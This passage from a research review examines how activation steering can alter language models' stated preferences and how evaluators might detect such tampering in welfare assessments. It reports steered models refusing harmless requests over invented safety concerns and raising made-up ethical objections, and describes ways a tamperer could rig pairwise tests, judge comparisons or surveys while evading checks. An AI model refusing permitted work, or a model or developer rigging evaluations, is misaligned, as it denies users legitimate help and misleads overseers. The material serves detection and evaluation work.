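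This has limits. Gilg and colleagues' abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, described the preference representation as "largely shared across personas", but the current version of the paper says only that some preference information transfers. The team also trained a copy of Qwen to be a sadist, which put the persona into its weights rather than its prompt. The ordinary assistant's probe was useless for predicting this copy's preferences, with a correlation of −0.10. That experiment didn't involve steering, but it suggests that a tamperer might need a new vector after the model is trained further.

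### How large the effect is in log-odds

Percentages are a poor measure of steering because they bunch up near 0 and 100. Going from 50% to 60% takes a much smaller push than going from 89% to 99%. Log-odds avoid this problem:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Log-odds are 0 at a probability of 50%, about 4.6 at 99% and about −4.6 at 1%. Under the logistic rule, the log-odds of choosing task A over task B equal the gap between their utility scores. Steering both tasks at full strength therefore looks like adding 4.6 to a gap of zero. That is about 800 Elo points, compared with an uncertainty of roughly 49 points for one task in Anthropic's tournament.

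The same conversion makes it easier to compare the other results from Gemma.

| Set-up | Favoured task chosen | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant, both tasks steered | 99% | 4.6 |
| Average of six personas, both tasks steered | 95% | 2.9 |
| Evil persona, both tasks steered | 94% | 2.8 |
| Evil persona with instructions in an earlier message, both tasks steered | 90% | 2.2 |
| Evil persona, vector added to one task only | 72% | 0.9 |

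The figure of 4.6 probably understates the steering's effect, because it comes from an average over many pairs. Suppose that in every pair Gemma prefers one task by 3 points of utility. Half the time the steering favors the task Gemma already prefers, and half the time it has to overcome the 3-point gap. To reach 99% overall, the steering would have to add about 6.9 points.

The figure is also imprecise, since log-odds change quickly when probabilities are near 0% or 100%. If Gemma picked the disfavoured task in 6 trials out of 600, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.5% to 2.2%, or −5.4 to −3.8 in log-odds. Trials with the same pair of tasks aren't fully independent, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

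A tamperer would rarely want an effect this large. Moving a preference from 50% to 55% raises its log-odds by only 0.2. If log-odds rise in proportion to steering strength, steering both tasks at about 0.0026 would be enough, an edit about 0.25% as long as a typical vector. The effect may not be proportional, and *Why Steering Works* fits a curve in which it weakens at high strengths. But Gemma's choices respond so strongly at 0.06 that a small, useful bias would probably need only a small edit.

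### Why the first attempt was much weaker

*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier forum report from the same project, found a much smaller effect on Gemma, with steering moving the choice by about 17 percentage points. If the starting point was 50%, that is a shift of about 0.7 in log-odds, less than a sixth of the later figure. The report called its causal evidence weak and listed the modest effect of steering as an open question.

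The two versions differed in several ways. The earlier one used a probe from layer 31 and the token that opens the model's reply, while the later one used a probe trained at layer 23 on the token that closes the user's message. The maximum steering strength rose from 0.05 to 0.06. The earlier version used 300 borderline pairs, in which Gemma picked each task at least 20% of the time, and the later one used the 150 pairs balanced for harm.

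The paper doesn't say which change made the difference, but the layer is the most likely reason. Greater strength is unlikely to explain it, because the earlier effect peaked at 0.03 and extra strength didn't help. The choice of pairs should have had the opposite effect, since borderline preferences are the easiest to change. Layer 31 is close to where the probe predicts preferences best, but steering works on Gemma in layers 17 to 26, so choosing a layer by how well it predicts preferences would have led to a poor place to steer.

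The weak result from the first attempt therefore understated what steering could do. An evaluator who tries and fails to steer a model, then concludes that nobody else could, may be underestimating steering in the same way.

### How far to trust the 99%

The team chose layer 23 by testing 50 pairs at strengths up to 0.05. It then ran the 150 pairs and extended the range to 0.06 after looking at the results. In a coherence check that informed this decision, another AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether each reply made sense. Replies got worse beyond 0.06, with about 90% passing at 0.10. Two pairs appeared in both sets, and 38 of the 150 contained a task from the first set.

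Choosing the range afterwards slightly inflates the headline figure, but it can't explain most of the effect. In their comparison of Gemma with Qwen, Gilg and colleagues used a strength of 0.05 and report a 94-point swing for Gemma, which corresponds to choosing the favoured task about 97% of the time, or log-odds of 3.5. The problem matters less for tampering than for science, because a tamperer could tune the strength on the same test the evaluator would use.

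Other directions besides the preference vector also carry information about preferences. The team removed the preference vector from the recorded activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process. The new probes predicted scores on familiar kinds of task almost as well as the original probe. They did much worse on new topics, so the original direction seems to capture something more general. The team didn't report steering with the other directions, which may steer badly even though they predict well.

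Gemma also doesn't seem to need this direction to make its usual choices. When the team erased it from every token, Gemma's usual choice stayed the same in 98% to 99% of pairs, even with the erasure at layer 23. Erasing random directions changed more choices, up to a quarter of them. The team's simplest explanation is that the choice depends on many directions at once, so removing this one changes little. Steering would then work because later layers respond to a large change along the direction, even if its normal variation has little effect. The experiments show that someone can use the vector to control Gemma's choices, which is all a tamperer needs, but they don't show that it stores Gemma's preferences.

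### The failure on Qwen

On Qwen-3.5-122B, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.946 with the fitted scores at its best layer, yet steering at a strength of 0.05 produced a swing of at most 6 percentage points. Much greater strengths at that layer, up to twice the length of a typical vector, produced swings of 5 to 17 points, which didn't grow steadily with strength.

Gilg and colleagues suggest that Qwen's mixture-of-experts design may be responsible. In Qwen, a router sends each token through a few of many smaller networks, while in Gemma, a dense model, every token passes through the whole network. The team cites other work in which steering a single direction has weaker effects on mixture-of-experts models, and in which methods that account for the routing restore some control.

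A simpler explanation is that steering may have done little on Qwen because the team tried the wrong layers. On Gemma, steering worked from layer 17 to layer 26 of 62, or about 27% to 42% of the way through the model. On Qwen, the team tried layers at 25%, 50%, 58%, 69%, 79% and 90%, none of them in that range. It tested the greater strengths only at 79%, far deeper than the point where steering stopped working on Gemma. The best depth may differ between models, but the first attempt on Gemma also had little effect, apparently because it used the wrong layers.

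The Qwen experiment was also a pilot with only ten pairs of tasks. It shows that the method used on Gemma doesn't automatically work on Qwen, but it's much weaker evidence that Qwen's choices are hard to steer.

### Emotion vectors in Claude and Llama

Steering the words of an option has also changed a Claude model's choices. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's older models. They had it write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions.

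The researchers then had Claude choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and calculated Elo ratings from its choices. The activities ranged from explaining science in simple terms to defrauding elderly people. They split the activities into two equal groups and steered the words of one group at several middle layers. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the steered activities by 212 Elo points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Across the 35 emotions they tried, the better an emotion's activation had predicted which activities Claude liked, the more its vector raised the steered activities' ratings, with a correlation of 0.85.

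The effect on choices between the two groups is larger than these figures. Elo points normally pass from one option to another, and the published ratings average almost exactly 1,500, a common starting value. If the steered half rose by 212 points, the other half must have fallen by about 212. The gap between them then changed by 424 points, or 2.4 in log-odds, enough to turn an even choice into one of about 92% to 8%. For "hostile", the gap changed by about 3.5 in log-odds in the other direction.

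These large effects came from a large edit. Its strength was 0.5 times the length of a typical vector, more than eight times the maximum for Gemma, and it covered several layers instead of one. At such strengths, Claude's descriptions of an activity started to stray from what the activity was. However, the researchers made these vectors without using any of Claude's choices, so a tamperer could make them from a set of stories without first running thousands of comparisons.

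Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model with public weights, and reproduced much of it. For 139 of the 171 emotions, activation on an activity's words correlated at least moderately with Llama's preference for the activity. Hong counts nine of eleven criteria as met, although the report's list marks ten as passed. The tenth, the correlation between prediction and steering, passes only because the criterion ignores the correlation's sign.

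The correlation was negative in Llama (−0.962) but positive in Claude (0.85), so when Hong steered Llama with emotions that went with liked activities, the ratings tended to fall. Only 3 of 35 vectors moved the ratings in the expected direction. According to Hong, positive emotions did raise the ratings of helpful activities but lowered those of unpleasant and harmful ones by more, which made the average effect negative. An earlier version of the experiment, with fewer kinds of activity and no harmful ones, had produced the expected signs.

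Whatever the explanation, the effects were tiny. Steering with "content" lowered the average by 4.6 Elo points, and "hostile" raised it by 0.7. Even after doubling to allow for the unsteered half, the 4.6-point fall would only lower a 50% chance of being chosen to about 49%. A correlation close to −1 shows that the effects followed a consistent pattern, but it doesn't measure their size, and effects this small would be of little use to a tamperer.

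Hong attributes the difference in size to Llama's weaker preferences. Llama's ratings covered a range about 3.6 times narrower than Claude's, but the effect of the positive emotion was about 46 times smaller. The choice of layers may explain part of the remaining factor of about 13. Sofroniew and colleagues found that steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers, and they steered several of them. Hong steered a single layer about two thirds of the way through, and acknowledges that the number of layers could affect the result. As with Qwen, reading preferences from the activations worked well, but steering them with the same kind of vector did not.

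### Steering judgements in general

Steering can also change a model's judgement without singling out one option. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) had Qwen2.5-14B support or oppose 175 statements on value questions, such as whether abortion should be legal. They then found the direction along which the model's last-token activations varied most. At layer 28 of 48, a statement's position along this direction correlated with the model's answer at 0.89. They call this direction the valence-assent axis because it tracks both what the model treats as good and what it treats as true.

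Adding this vector changed the model's support for the statements and its ratings of whether news headlines were positive or negative. The results held in eight models from four families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Five were Qwen models, all dense. This makes it less likely that the failure on Qwen-3.5-122B has to do with the Qwen family as a whole, although Lu and colleagues used a different kind of steering.

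They added the vector at every token of the text, and this limits which preferences it can change. Steering strongly affected choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", but had no clear effect on choices between "apple" and "banana", where any effect was at most about a tenth as large. Because they added the same vector to both words, steering could favour the more positive one but would not be expected to favour a particular fruit. To make a model prefer one harmless task over another, someone would have to treat the two tasks differently, as Gilg and colleagues did.

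The steered models also argued for their new answers. In one test, a model had to judge whether one word came before another in the alphabet and explain why. When steered towards the wrong answer, it put "ice" before "house" and claimed that "i" comes before "h". On debatable topics such as whether aliens have visited Earth, it picked evidence for whichever side the steering favoured. An evaluator who asks a steered model to justify a preference might therefore get a sensible argument for it. It's uncertain whether this would also happen when someone steers only the words of an option and stops before the model explains itself.

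When researchers use models as judges, the models tend to favour their own writing. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this bias from Llama 3.1 8B. The model compared its own summaries of news articles with summaries by GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model. Three other models voted on which summary was better, so the researchers could separate biased choices from justified ones.

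Three of their four steering vectors reversed 97% of the biased choices, compared with 49% for ordinary fine-tuning and none for a prompt that warned the judge about the bias. But the vectors made by averaging, as in the contrast method, also reversed about 90% of the cases in which Llama had rightly preferred its own summary. They mostly pushed Llama towards the other model's summary, whether or not it was better. That makes them poor at correcting bias, but they would work well for rigging a comparison, including one where a model grades the answers in a welfare assessment.

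Barzdukas and colleagues had each pair judged in both orders and dropped the pairs where the answer depended on the order. They still suspect that a bias toward one position affected their results. Their averaged vectors came from the last ten tokens of the text, by which point the model may have chosen a position as well as a summary. Such a vector could partly encode "choose the other position" instead of "choose the other author".

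## What the steering changes: the valuation, the meaning or the answer label

Suppose an evaluator asks a model whether it would rather (A) sort abusive messages or (B) plan a garden. The model normally picks the garden, but after steering it picks the messages. The steering may have changed the model's valuation, so that it rates the sorting task more highly. It may have changed how the model interprets the task, so that it treats the task as milder than described. Or it may have made the model more likely to answer "A", whichever task has that label.

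Changes to the valuation, the meaning or the answer label can all produce the same entry in the evaluator's results, but they predict different results in other tests. If steering changed the valuation, the model should still prefer the sorting task when it is labelled B, when the model answers in a full sentence, and when the alternative is something other than gardening. If steering changed how the model interprets the task, the same should be true, but the model should also describe the task wrongly. If steering pushed the model towards answering "A", it should make the model more likely to choose gardening when that option is labelled A.

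The difference matters even more for conclusions about welfare. A hospital patient may choose porridge over soup because a drug has changed how porridge tastes, because the menu is badly translated, or because somebody swapped the boxes on the form. Only the drug changes what the patient likes. Steering that only pushes the model towards a letter makes its answer false, while steering that changes the valuation makes the answer true of the steered model but false of the unsteered one that users will meet. If models have welfare at all, changing a valuation might also affect it. Gilg and colleagues note that some theories of consciousness treat representations of how good or bad things are as necessary, though not sufficient, for experiences that feel good or bad. They don't take their results to show that models have such experiences.

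### A fixed vector with new labels

The clearest evidence that steering can push a model towards an answer label comes from *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, which kept a steering vector fixed and changed only what the answer letters stood for. Its main dataset, NormBank, rates a behaviour as taboo, normal or expected depending on the situation. For example, cooking on a boat is expected of the chef but taboo for the engineer.

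The researchers gave a model two versions of a scenario that differed in such a detail, with A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected as the possible answers. They then made a vector by the contrast method, using activations from the last token before the answer. When the right answer changes from taboo to expected, its letter also changes from A to C, so the subtraction doesn't remove the letter. The vector can therefore contain both changes, and no test with the same lettering can separate them.

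So they kept the vector, its layer, position and strength fixed, and tried the five other ways of assigning the labels to the letters. In one of these, A stands for "expected", B for "taboo" and C for "normal". A vector meant to move the model from "taboo" to "expected" should then raise A relative to B if it carries the meaning. If it carries the letters, it should raise C relative to A, which favours "normal" over "expected", the answer it was meant to promote.

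The effect was largest for the letters. The table gives the changes in log-odds, averaged over four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three vectors (taboo to normal, taboo to expected and normal to expected). The researchers subtracted the effect of random vectors of the same length.

| What A, B and C stand for | Shift towards the original letters | Shift towards the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
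| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

In the worked example, the shift of 3.00 would turn an even choice between the old letters into a 95% to 5% split. The shift of −0.33 would lower the probability of choosing the intended meaning from 50% to about 42%. Only the first two remappings give every label a new letter, and in both the vector moved the models away from the intended meaning. In the other three, one label keeps its letter, so a push between letters can look partly like an effect on meaning. For example, when taboo stays at A, any push away from A is also a push away from taboo.

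The researchers also varied the order of the rows and replaced the labels A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. The effect depended more on a label's place in its series (C, Z or 3) than on its row on the page, but it was much weaker with the new labels. In Mistral, the shift fell from 4.68 with A, B and C to 0.97 with X, Y and Z and 0.32 with digits. Much of the vector's effect therefore depended on the letters the researchers used when they made it.

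They also located the part of the vector that does this. For each of a set of training prompts, they calculated which small change in the activations would most raise one letter's score over another's. A few directions, between 4 and 16 depending on the model, captured over 90% of these changes. The researchers then split the steering vector v into a part that lies within those directions and a remainder at right angles to it, so that

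|v|² = |v_letters|² + |v_rest|²

The part of the vector within the letter directions had only 15.4% of the squared norm, or about 39% of the vector's length. On its own, it produced 96.3% of the shift towards the original letters, while the remainder produced 1.0%. Removing the letter part didn't reveal an effect on meaning, since the remainder moved the probability gap between the intended answer and its rival by only 0.6 percentage points.

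Taking the vector at the end of the scenario, before the model had seen the question or the options, cut the shift towards the original letters by 98%. But that vector also had almost no effect on meaning, so it was mostly just a bad steering vector. This is a problem for anyone who steers lettered tests. Ye and colleagues say that vectors from the end of a prompt work because they capture what the model is about to do, which in a lettered test is to write a letter.

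### Where the meaning wins

Steering sometimes has a larger effect on the meaning than on the original letters. This happened in all five remappings on Social Chemistry 101, another dataset in the same study, which has short descriptions of actions that are bad, ok or good. In the clearest case, the probability gap moved by about 20 percentage points towards the intended meaning and by 10 towards the original letter.

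The choice of layer may explain much of the difference between the datasets. In this test, the researchers steered three of the four models at earlier layers, about halfway through instead of three quarters. When they steered at the halfway point on NormBank, meaning also came out slightly ahead. The difference therefore doesn't establish that models have a firmer grasp of good and bad than of taboo and expected.

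The result also depends on the model. On a third dataset, about whether one sentence implies another, Gemma, Llama and Mistral followed the letters under every remapping, while Qwen followed the meaning. Qwen did the same on NormBank once the researchers varied the rows and the kinds of label.

A tamperer could fix the problem fairly easily by making a vector under each of the six letterings and averaging them, which cancels much of the letters' effect. When the researchers did this, the averaged vector followed meaning more than letters in three of the four models, though in Mistral it still followed letters slightly more. The averaged vector was weaker than the original under the original lettering (1.26 against 4.62) but stronger when the model had to answer with the label itself.

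Even a strong effect on answer letters may not predict what a model does when it writes freely. The same study tested published vectors for three behaviours on two Llama 2 models. The refusal vector made the models much more likely to choose the letter that stood for refusal, but they refused no more often in their own words. The flattery vector increased flattery in free text but not on the lettered questions. A welfare assessment that combined pairwise choices with interviews could therefore get contradictory results from a single vector.

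### Steering the option instead of the answer

All of these vectors acted at the last token before the answer. Gilg and colleagues instead steered the words of the tasks themselves, and Gemma's choice of the favoured task ranged from 1% to 99%. This result is much harder to explain as a bias towards one answer letter, because they trained their probe on prompts that contained a single task and no answer letters. They also showed every pair in both orders, so if the vector had only made "A" more likely, Gemma would have chosen the favoured task about half the time.

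The answer letter, or at least the position, seems to enter later. The team had copied activations from the token that closes the user's message, and a follow-up on 200 prompts tested what information those activations contain. Copying them from the same prompt with the tasks in reverse order flipped about 84% of choices. The figure was still about 75% when the receiving prompt called its tasks 1 and 2 instead of A and B. When the receiving prompt contained two entirely different tasks, 31% of choices flipped, apparently because the copied activations also indicated a place in the list.

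By the end of the prompt, Gemma seems to have stored both the task it prefers and that task's position. Editing the activations there could change either one, while editing them at an option's words acts earlier, before Gemma has stored its choice at the end of the prompt. An evaluator who swaps the labels would therefore be more likely to expose a crude edit at the end of the prompt than one at the option's words.

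Even with the answer letter ruled out, the edit could have changed how Gemma read the steered task or marked it as the one to pick, without making Gemma like it more.

### Disliked or misread

There is decent evidence that the preference vector tracks valuation when the model is not being steered. Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma a maths problem about cheese and told it either that it loved cheese and found maths tedious, or the reverse. Across 48 such conditions, changes in the probe's score correlated at 0.88 with changes in the model's choices. The task stayed the same and each instruction gave the model one reason to like it and one to dislike it, so neither the topic nor a simple order to like the task could explain the correlation.

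The probe's reversal under the evil persona is further evidence. Gemma's probe scored harmless replies 4.52 points above harmful ones without the persona and 1.15 points below them with it. The text-embedding probe scored harmless replies higher in both cases, by 3.23 points without the persona and 1.01 with it. But the comparison is imperfect, because an instruction to lie did reverse the text-embedding probe's scores for true and false statements.

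Gemma's probe also separated the true statements from the false ones by about 1.9 standard deviations, although it was trained only on choices between tasks. The direction therefore seems to represent something broader than enjoying a task, perhaps closer to approval. Adding it to a passage could make later layers treat the passage as more attractive, more truthful or less harmful, qualities that often occur together in ordinary text.

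Steering Gemma during open-ended replies had effects that are hard to describe as more or less liking. At a strength of 0.05, the model rated its willingness to do something as 0 with the vector subtracted and 12 with it added, both outside the 1 to 10 scale it was given. With the vector subtracted, it refused harmless requests, citing invented safety concerns. With the vector added, it expressed preferences of its own and turned down work it treated as beneath it. If the vector only controlled how much Gemma liked its tasks, adding it should have made the model more eager to work. However, these are selected examples, and the off-scale ratings are better evidence that the model's attitude changed than of how much it changed.

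The same steering also changed whether the model would answer. Adding the vector raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, and subtracting it lowered compliance with harmless ones from 100% to 70%. A welfare score that leaves out refusals could therefore mix what the model likes with what it is willing to answer. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) describes a similar problem in tests of social bias, where a steered model's score can reflect both a change in bias and a change in how often the model gives a definite answer.

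In the most revealing experiment, Gilg and colleagues steered a single passage in a long prompt. In one scenario, a finance chief asks for help with an email that tips off a friend about a secret acquisition, and Gemma would normally object. Adding the vector to the incriminating passage while the model processed the prompt suppressed the objection. The team also wrote a harmless version of each scenario, with a routine detail in place of the wrongdoing, and subtracted the vector from that detail. Gemma never raised an ethical concern about these versions without steering, but with steering it did so in 49% of runs (about 22 of 45, from nine scenarios run five times each). When the team instead steered a neutral passage of similar length elsewhere in the same prompt, Gemma raised a concern in 2% of runs (about one of 45).

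This looks like a changed reading, because the model reports a problem that isn't in the text, but a changed valuation could produce the same reply. If a passage registers as bad and the model has to comment on it, it may make up a reason, much as the models steered by Lu and colleagues argued that "i" comes before "h". The neutral passage rules out a general tendency to complain, but it doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. A made-up ethical concern probably needs something in the text to build on, and an email from a finance chief offers more of that than most neutral passages do.

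Evaluators could distinguish a change in valuation from a change in meaning by asking the steered model factual questions about the passage, such as who received the email and whether its contents were secret. If the model answered correctly and still objected, the steering would have changed its valuation, but if it wrongly said that the email revealed a secret, the steering would have changed its reading of the passage. In a preference test, evaluators could ask the model to restate each task as well as choose between them. Steering seems likely to change both to some degree, since a model trained on human text would have seen few harmful acts described as pleasant and few harmless ones condemned.

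### What a changed value would have to do

Another way to test for a changed valuation is to check whether later computation uses the edited quantity as a value. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, ran this kind of test on a simpler quantity. They trained models to follow a sequence of moves in a puzzle and write down the state after each one. They then edited the activations at a written state to encode a different state, without changing the visible text. The puzzle's rules determine how the next move changes each state, so the researchers could predict what the model would write next if it used the edited state.

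In two versions of the puzzle, the model's next state matched the edited value in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for random edits. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed accordingly, so the edit hadn't just pushed the model towards a fixed answer.

Shih and colleagues compared ordinary steering vectors with the natural change in a model's state when it is given proper examples of a task. The vectors made models turn verbs into the past tense or translate English into Spanish. They were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama, and when scaled down to the natural size, they had almost no effect. The vectors produced the right answers without recreating the state the model normally reaches. However, the researchers tested only one task on each model and had chosen settings where steering worked well.

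For preferences, a comparable test would check whether the model treats a steered task as more valuable in general. The model should choose the task over many alternatives, give up more points in a game to do it, and stop favoring it if the instructions attach a large enough penalty. Gilg and colleagues' results meet part of this standard, since their steering worked across many task pairs and personas. But steering that only marked a task as the one to pick could produce the same results, and only the trade-offs with points and penalties would show whether the model weighs the task against its drawbacks.

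Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, propose a stricter standard, under which researchers may set a feature only to values it takes on ordinary text. In one test, they take the value from a prompt where the model shows some behaviour, insert it into a similar prompt where the model doesn't, and check whether the behaviour appears. The reverse test inserts the value from the prompt without the behaviour into the prompt with it, and checks whether the behaviour goes away. The two tests can give different results. For directions that separate the known from the unknown, one test had the stronger effect in Gemma and the other in Llama. Similarly, adding the preference vector controls Gemma's choices, but erasing it hardly changes them. To infer a model's welfare from the vector, a researcher would therefore need tests like these, at strengths that occur naturally.

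### An imposed preference between numbers

The clearest evidence of how an imposed preference reaches the answer comes from a task that gives the model very little to value or misread. In *When Every Choice Is Correct* (Huang and Liu, 2026), models pick a whole number between 1 and 30. Every number in the range is correct, but models have strong favourites, and 17 is a common one. Huang and Liu use "preference" only to mean how a model spreads probability over valid answers.

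The researchers found a single neuron in Qwen3-4B that influences this choice. For one prompt, the unedited model gave 17 a 60% probability and 15 a 40% probability. When they raised the neuron's activation at the last position before the answer, the probabilities changed to 49% for 17 and 51% for 15, and the model's reply changed from 17 to 15. Both replies begin with the digit 1, so the visible text was identical until the second digit, and the researchers had already removed the edit when the model processed the 1.

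The edit changed the reply through the key-value cache. When the researchers copied the altered keys and values from the edited run into an unedited one, the reply changed to 15, as it had in the edited run. Copying only two of the six affected layers reproduced about 68% of the shift from 7 toward 5 as the next digit, which wasn't enough to change the answer. The values accounted for about 54% of the shift and the keys for about 14%.

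One attention head then accounted for about 82% of its layer's contribution through these values, but only 36% of the total shift. The other heads in that layer together had nearly the same immediate effect on the next digit, yet the single head's final effect was 4.5 times as large. Most of this gap came from how the last two layers responded. When the researchers held part of those layers' output fixed, the gap fell from 0.119 to 0.0025 in log-odds. An edit's immediate effect can therefore be a poor guide to its effect on the answer.

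The edit also shows that a single comparison can mislead. It made 17 less likely, and 17 lost its lead to 15. But it raised the log-odds of 17 against 23 by 0.40, so a pairwise test of those two numbers would suggest that the model had come to like 17 more.

This case is unusual because Huang and Liu chose the prompt because it produced a near tie. It was the only one of the 199 conditions they had measured in which an edit changed the most likely number. They then tried a new wording in which 7 led 5 by 10.93 in log-odds. The edit lowered the lead to 10.57, and the model still answered 17. An evaluator might have noticed this shift in the token probabilities, but could not have noticed it from the reply alone.

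The neuron also doesn't explain the model's ordinary preferences very well. Huang and Liu compared prompts that asked for a number with prompts that asked for a random number. Copying the whole residual stream at one position and layer from one kind of prompt to the other moved the answers 42% of the way towards those of the source prompt, by one measure of distance. Copying only the neuron's activation moved them slightly away from those answers. As with the preference vector, the neuron was effective for steering but didn't account for most of the natural difference in the model's answers.

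### When steering vectors fail

A steering vector that works on average can still fail on many individual questions. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested vectors made by the contrast method on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. On some questions such vectors have no effect, and on others they move the model in the wrong direction.

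Braun found that steering is less reliable when the differences between the paired examples used to produce a vector point in different directions, measured by cosine similarity, and when the two groups of examples overlap along the vector. He thinks this is because some behaviours don't correspond to a single straight direction, so adding the same vector everywhere can only approximate them. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found that simple measures of separation predicted success across several families of models. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* is more doubtful, and cites work in which such predictions didn't match the results well. It also points out that a space with d dimensions can have at most d directions at right angles to each other, so a model with more concepts than dimensions can't keep them all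 separate.

The failures have different causes. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorted them by the state of the model before steering. Most commonly, in 30% to 90% of failures depending on the model family, the prompt's activations already pointed away from the steering direction. In another 10% to 27%, the model was so sensitive to small disturbances at the steered layer that steering had almost no consistent effect.

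More strength overcomes some of this resistance at a price. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at standard strengths. Extreme strengths nearly always shifted the scores, but the replies often became incoherent or went off topic. A pairwise score can hide this damage. *Why Steering Works* treats the probability of each answer as a product:

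P(answer) = P(the reply is valid) × P(this answer, given a valid reply)

The first factor is the same for both answers, so it cancels when an evaluator compares them. Suppose a model picks task A 60% of the time, picks task B 30% of the time and writes nonsense the other 10%. If strong steering changes these figures to 8%, 1% and 91%, the odds of A over B rise from 2:1 to 8:1. An evaluator who discarded the nonsense would record a stronger preference for A, even though the model had almost stopped giving valid answers.

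Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, offer a more specific reason why steering can backfire. They argue that a vector for "correct answer" mainly tracks the probability the model assigns to each answer. In their experiments on a small Gemma model, adding such a vector favoured whichever answer the model already leaned towards, even if it was wrong. A preference vector with this flaw would strengthen a model's existing preferences instead of changing them as the tamperer wanted. Steering the words of the options doesn't seem to have this flaw on Gemma, because it could reverse the model's choice between a harmful task and a harmless one.

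A tamperer therefore couldn't assume that a vector that worked on a few trial questions would work on others. If it failed or backfired on some of the pairs in a preference test, the favoured task would win some comparisons by a wide margin and lose others it should have won. To avoid this, the tamperer would need to try the vector on the evaluator's questions, or very similar ones, before the test.

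## What the answers alone can reveal

An evaluator who sees only a model's replies can't look for a steering vector, but can change the questions and check whether the model's preference stays the same. This exposes tampering that pushes the model towards a particular answer letter or position in the list. Tampering that pushes the model towards a particular task, wherever it is listed, is much harder to catch. To detect it, the evaluator needs either a mistake by the tamperer or a trustworthy record of how the model answers without steering.

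### Swapping, relabelling and rewording

In the earlier choice between (A) sorting abusive messages and (B) planning a garden, the steering might favour the letter A, whichever option comes first, or the sorting task. The table shows what the model would pick in each case if the steering were strong enough to decide every answer.

| What the evaluator changes | Options, in order | Steering favours "A" | Steering favours first place | Steering favours sorting |
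|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A: sort, B: garden | Sort | Sort | Sort |
| Swaps the tasks | A: garden, B: sort | Garden | Garden | Sort |
| Swaps the letters | B: sort, A: garden | Garden | Sort | Sort |
| Swaps the whole lines | B: garden, A: sort | Sort | Garden | Sort |
| Rewords the tasks | A: clear out abusive posts, B: design a garden | Sort | Sort | Sort |

Swapping the tasks is enough to show that something other than the task decides the answer, and swapping the letters then shows whether it is the letter or the position. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* tested 108 combinations of meanings, labels and orders for each vector and test item. It also required each model to match labels to their meanings with at least 80% accuracy. An evaluator needs a similar safeguard, because a model that mixes up the labels will also change its answers.

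Untampered models have letter and position biases too, so an answer that changes when the options are swapped doesn't prove tampering. But evaluators should check each order separately before averaging. Suppose a model prefers sorting by 1 point of utility, and steering adds 4.6 to the log-odds of answering "A". The model then picks sorting 99.6% of the time when it is option A and 2.7% of the time when it is option B. The average is 51%, so a 73% preference looks like indifference. A developer who wanted a survey to find no strong values could steer the model this way. Mazeika and colleagues combined the counts from both orders, as many evaluators do, and scores fitted to combined counts would hide the pattern.

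Steering that favours sorting passes every test in the table, and the steering that Gilg and colleagues used on Gemma worked in both orders. Rewording the task is more likely to expose this tampering than the table suggests, because the steering code has to find the task's words in the prompt. If the code searches for an exact phrase, a new wording switches the steering off and the preference disappears. Rewording would be less likely to stop code that recognises the task by its meaning. The vector itself would probably still work after rewording, since the same one worked on Gemma across many different tasks.

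### Does the preference fit the model's other answers?

Another approach is to check a preference against the rest of what the model picks. The simplest version looks for cycles, which are rare in the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested. A stricter rule, called strong stochastic transitivity, uses the percentages as well. If a model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, then

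P(A over C) ≥ max(P(A over B), P(B over C))

If A beats B in 73% of trials and B beats C in 73%, A should beat C in at least 73%. A result of 60% would break this rule without creating a cycle.

If steering raises one option's score by the same amount in every comparison, it passes both checks no matter how many pairs the evaluator tries, because a model that genuinely valued the option that highly would make the same choices. Strong steering may even make the results look more coherent, because an option that wins 99% of its comparisons will rarely be part of a cycle.

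The edit becomes visible if its size depends on which task the steered task is compared with. Suppose tasks A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and steering adds 3 to C's score against A but nothing against B. Then C beats A, A beats B, and B beats C, each in 73% of trials, so the preferences form a cycle. This could happen if the vector fails on some pairs, or if the steering code detects only some of the evaluator's questions.

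Even a cycle like this would be weak evidence of tampering, because untampered models also produce cycles. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on every pair of items within four sets of 50. The models chose which city has more people, which isotope has the longer half-life, which joke is funnier, and which person a runaway car should hit. The study used four wordings, both orders and random labels. In nearly every case, the models broke the strict rule by more than random noise around a single ranking could explain. They still did so with the wording and order fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

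Their test assumes that every option's score has the same kind of noise. Mazeika and colleagues let each outcome have its own spread. Unequal spreads can break the strict rule even with a single ranking, but they can't produce a cycle, so they don't explain the athlete case.

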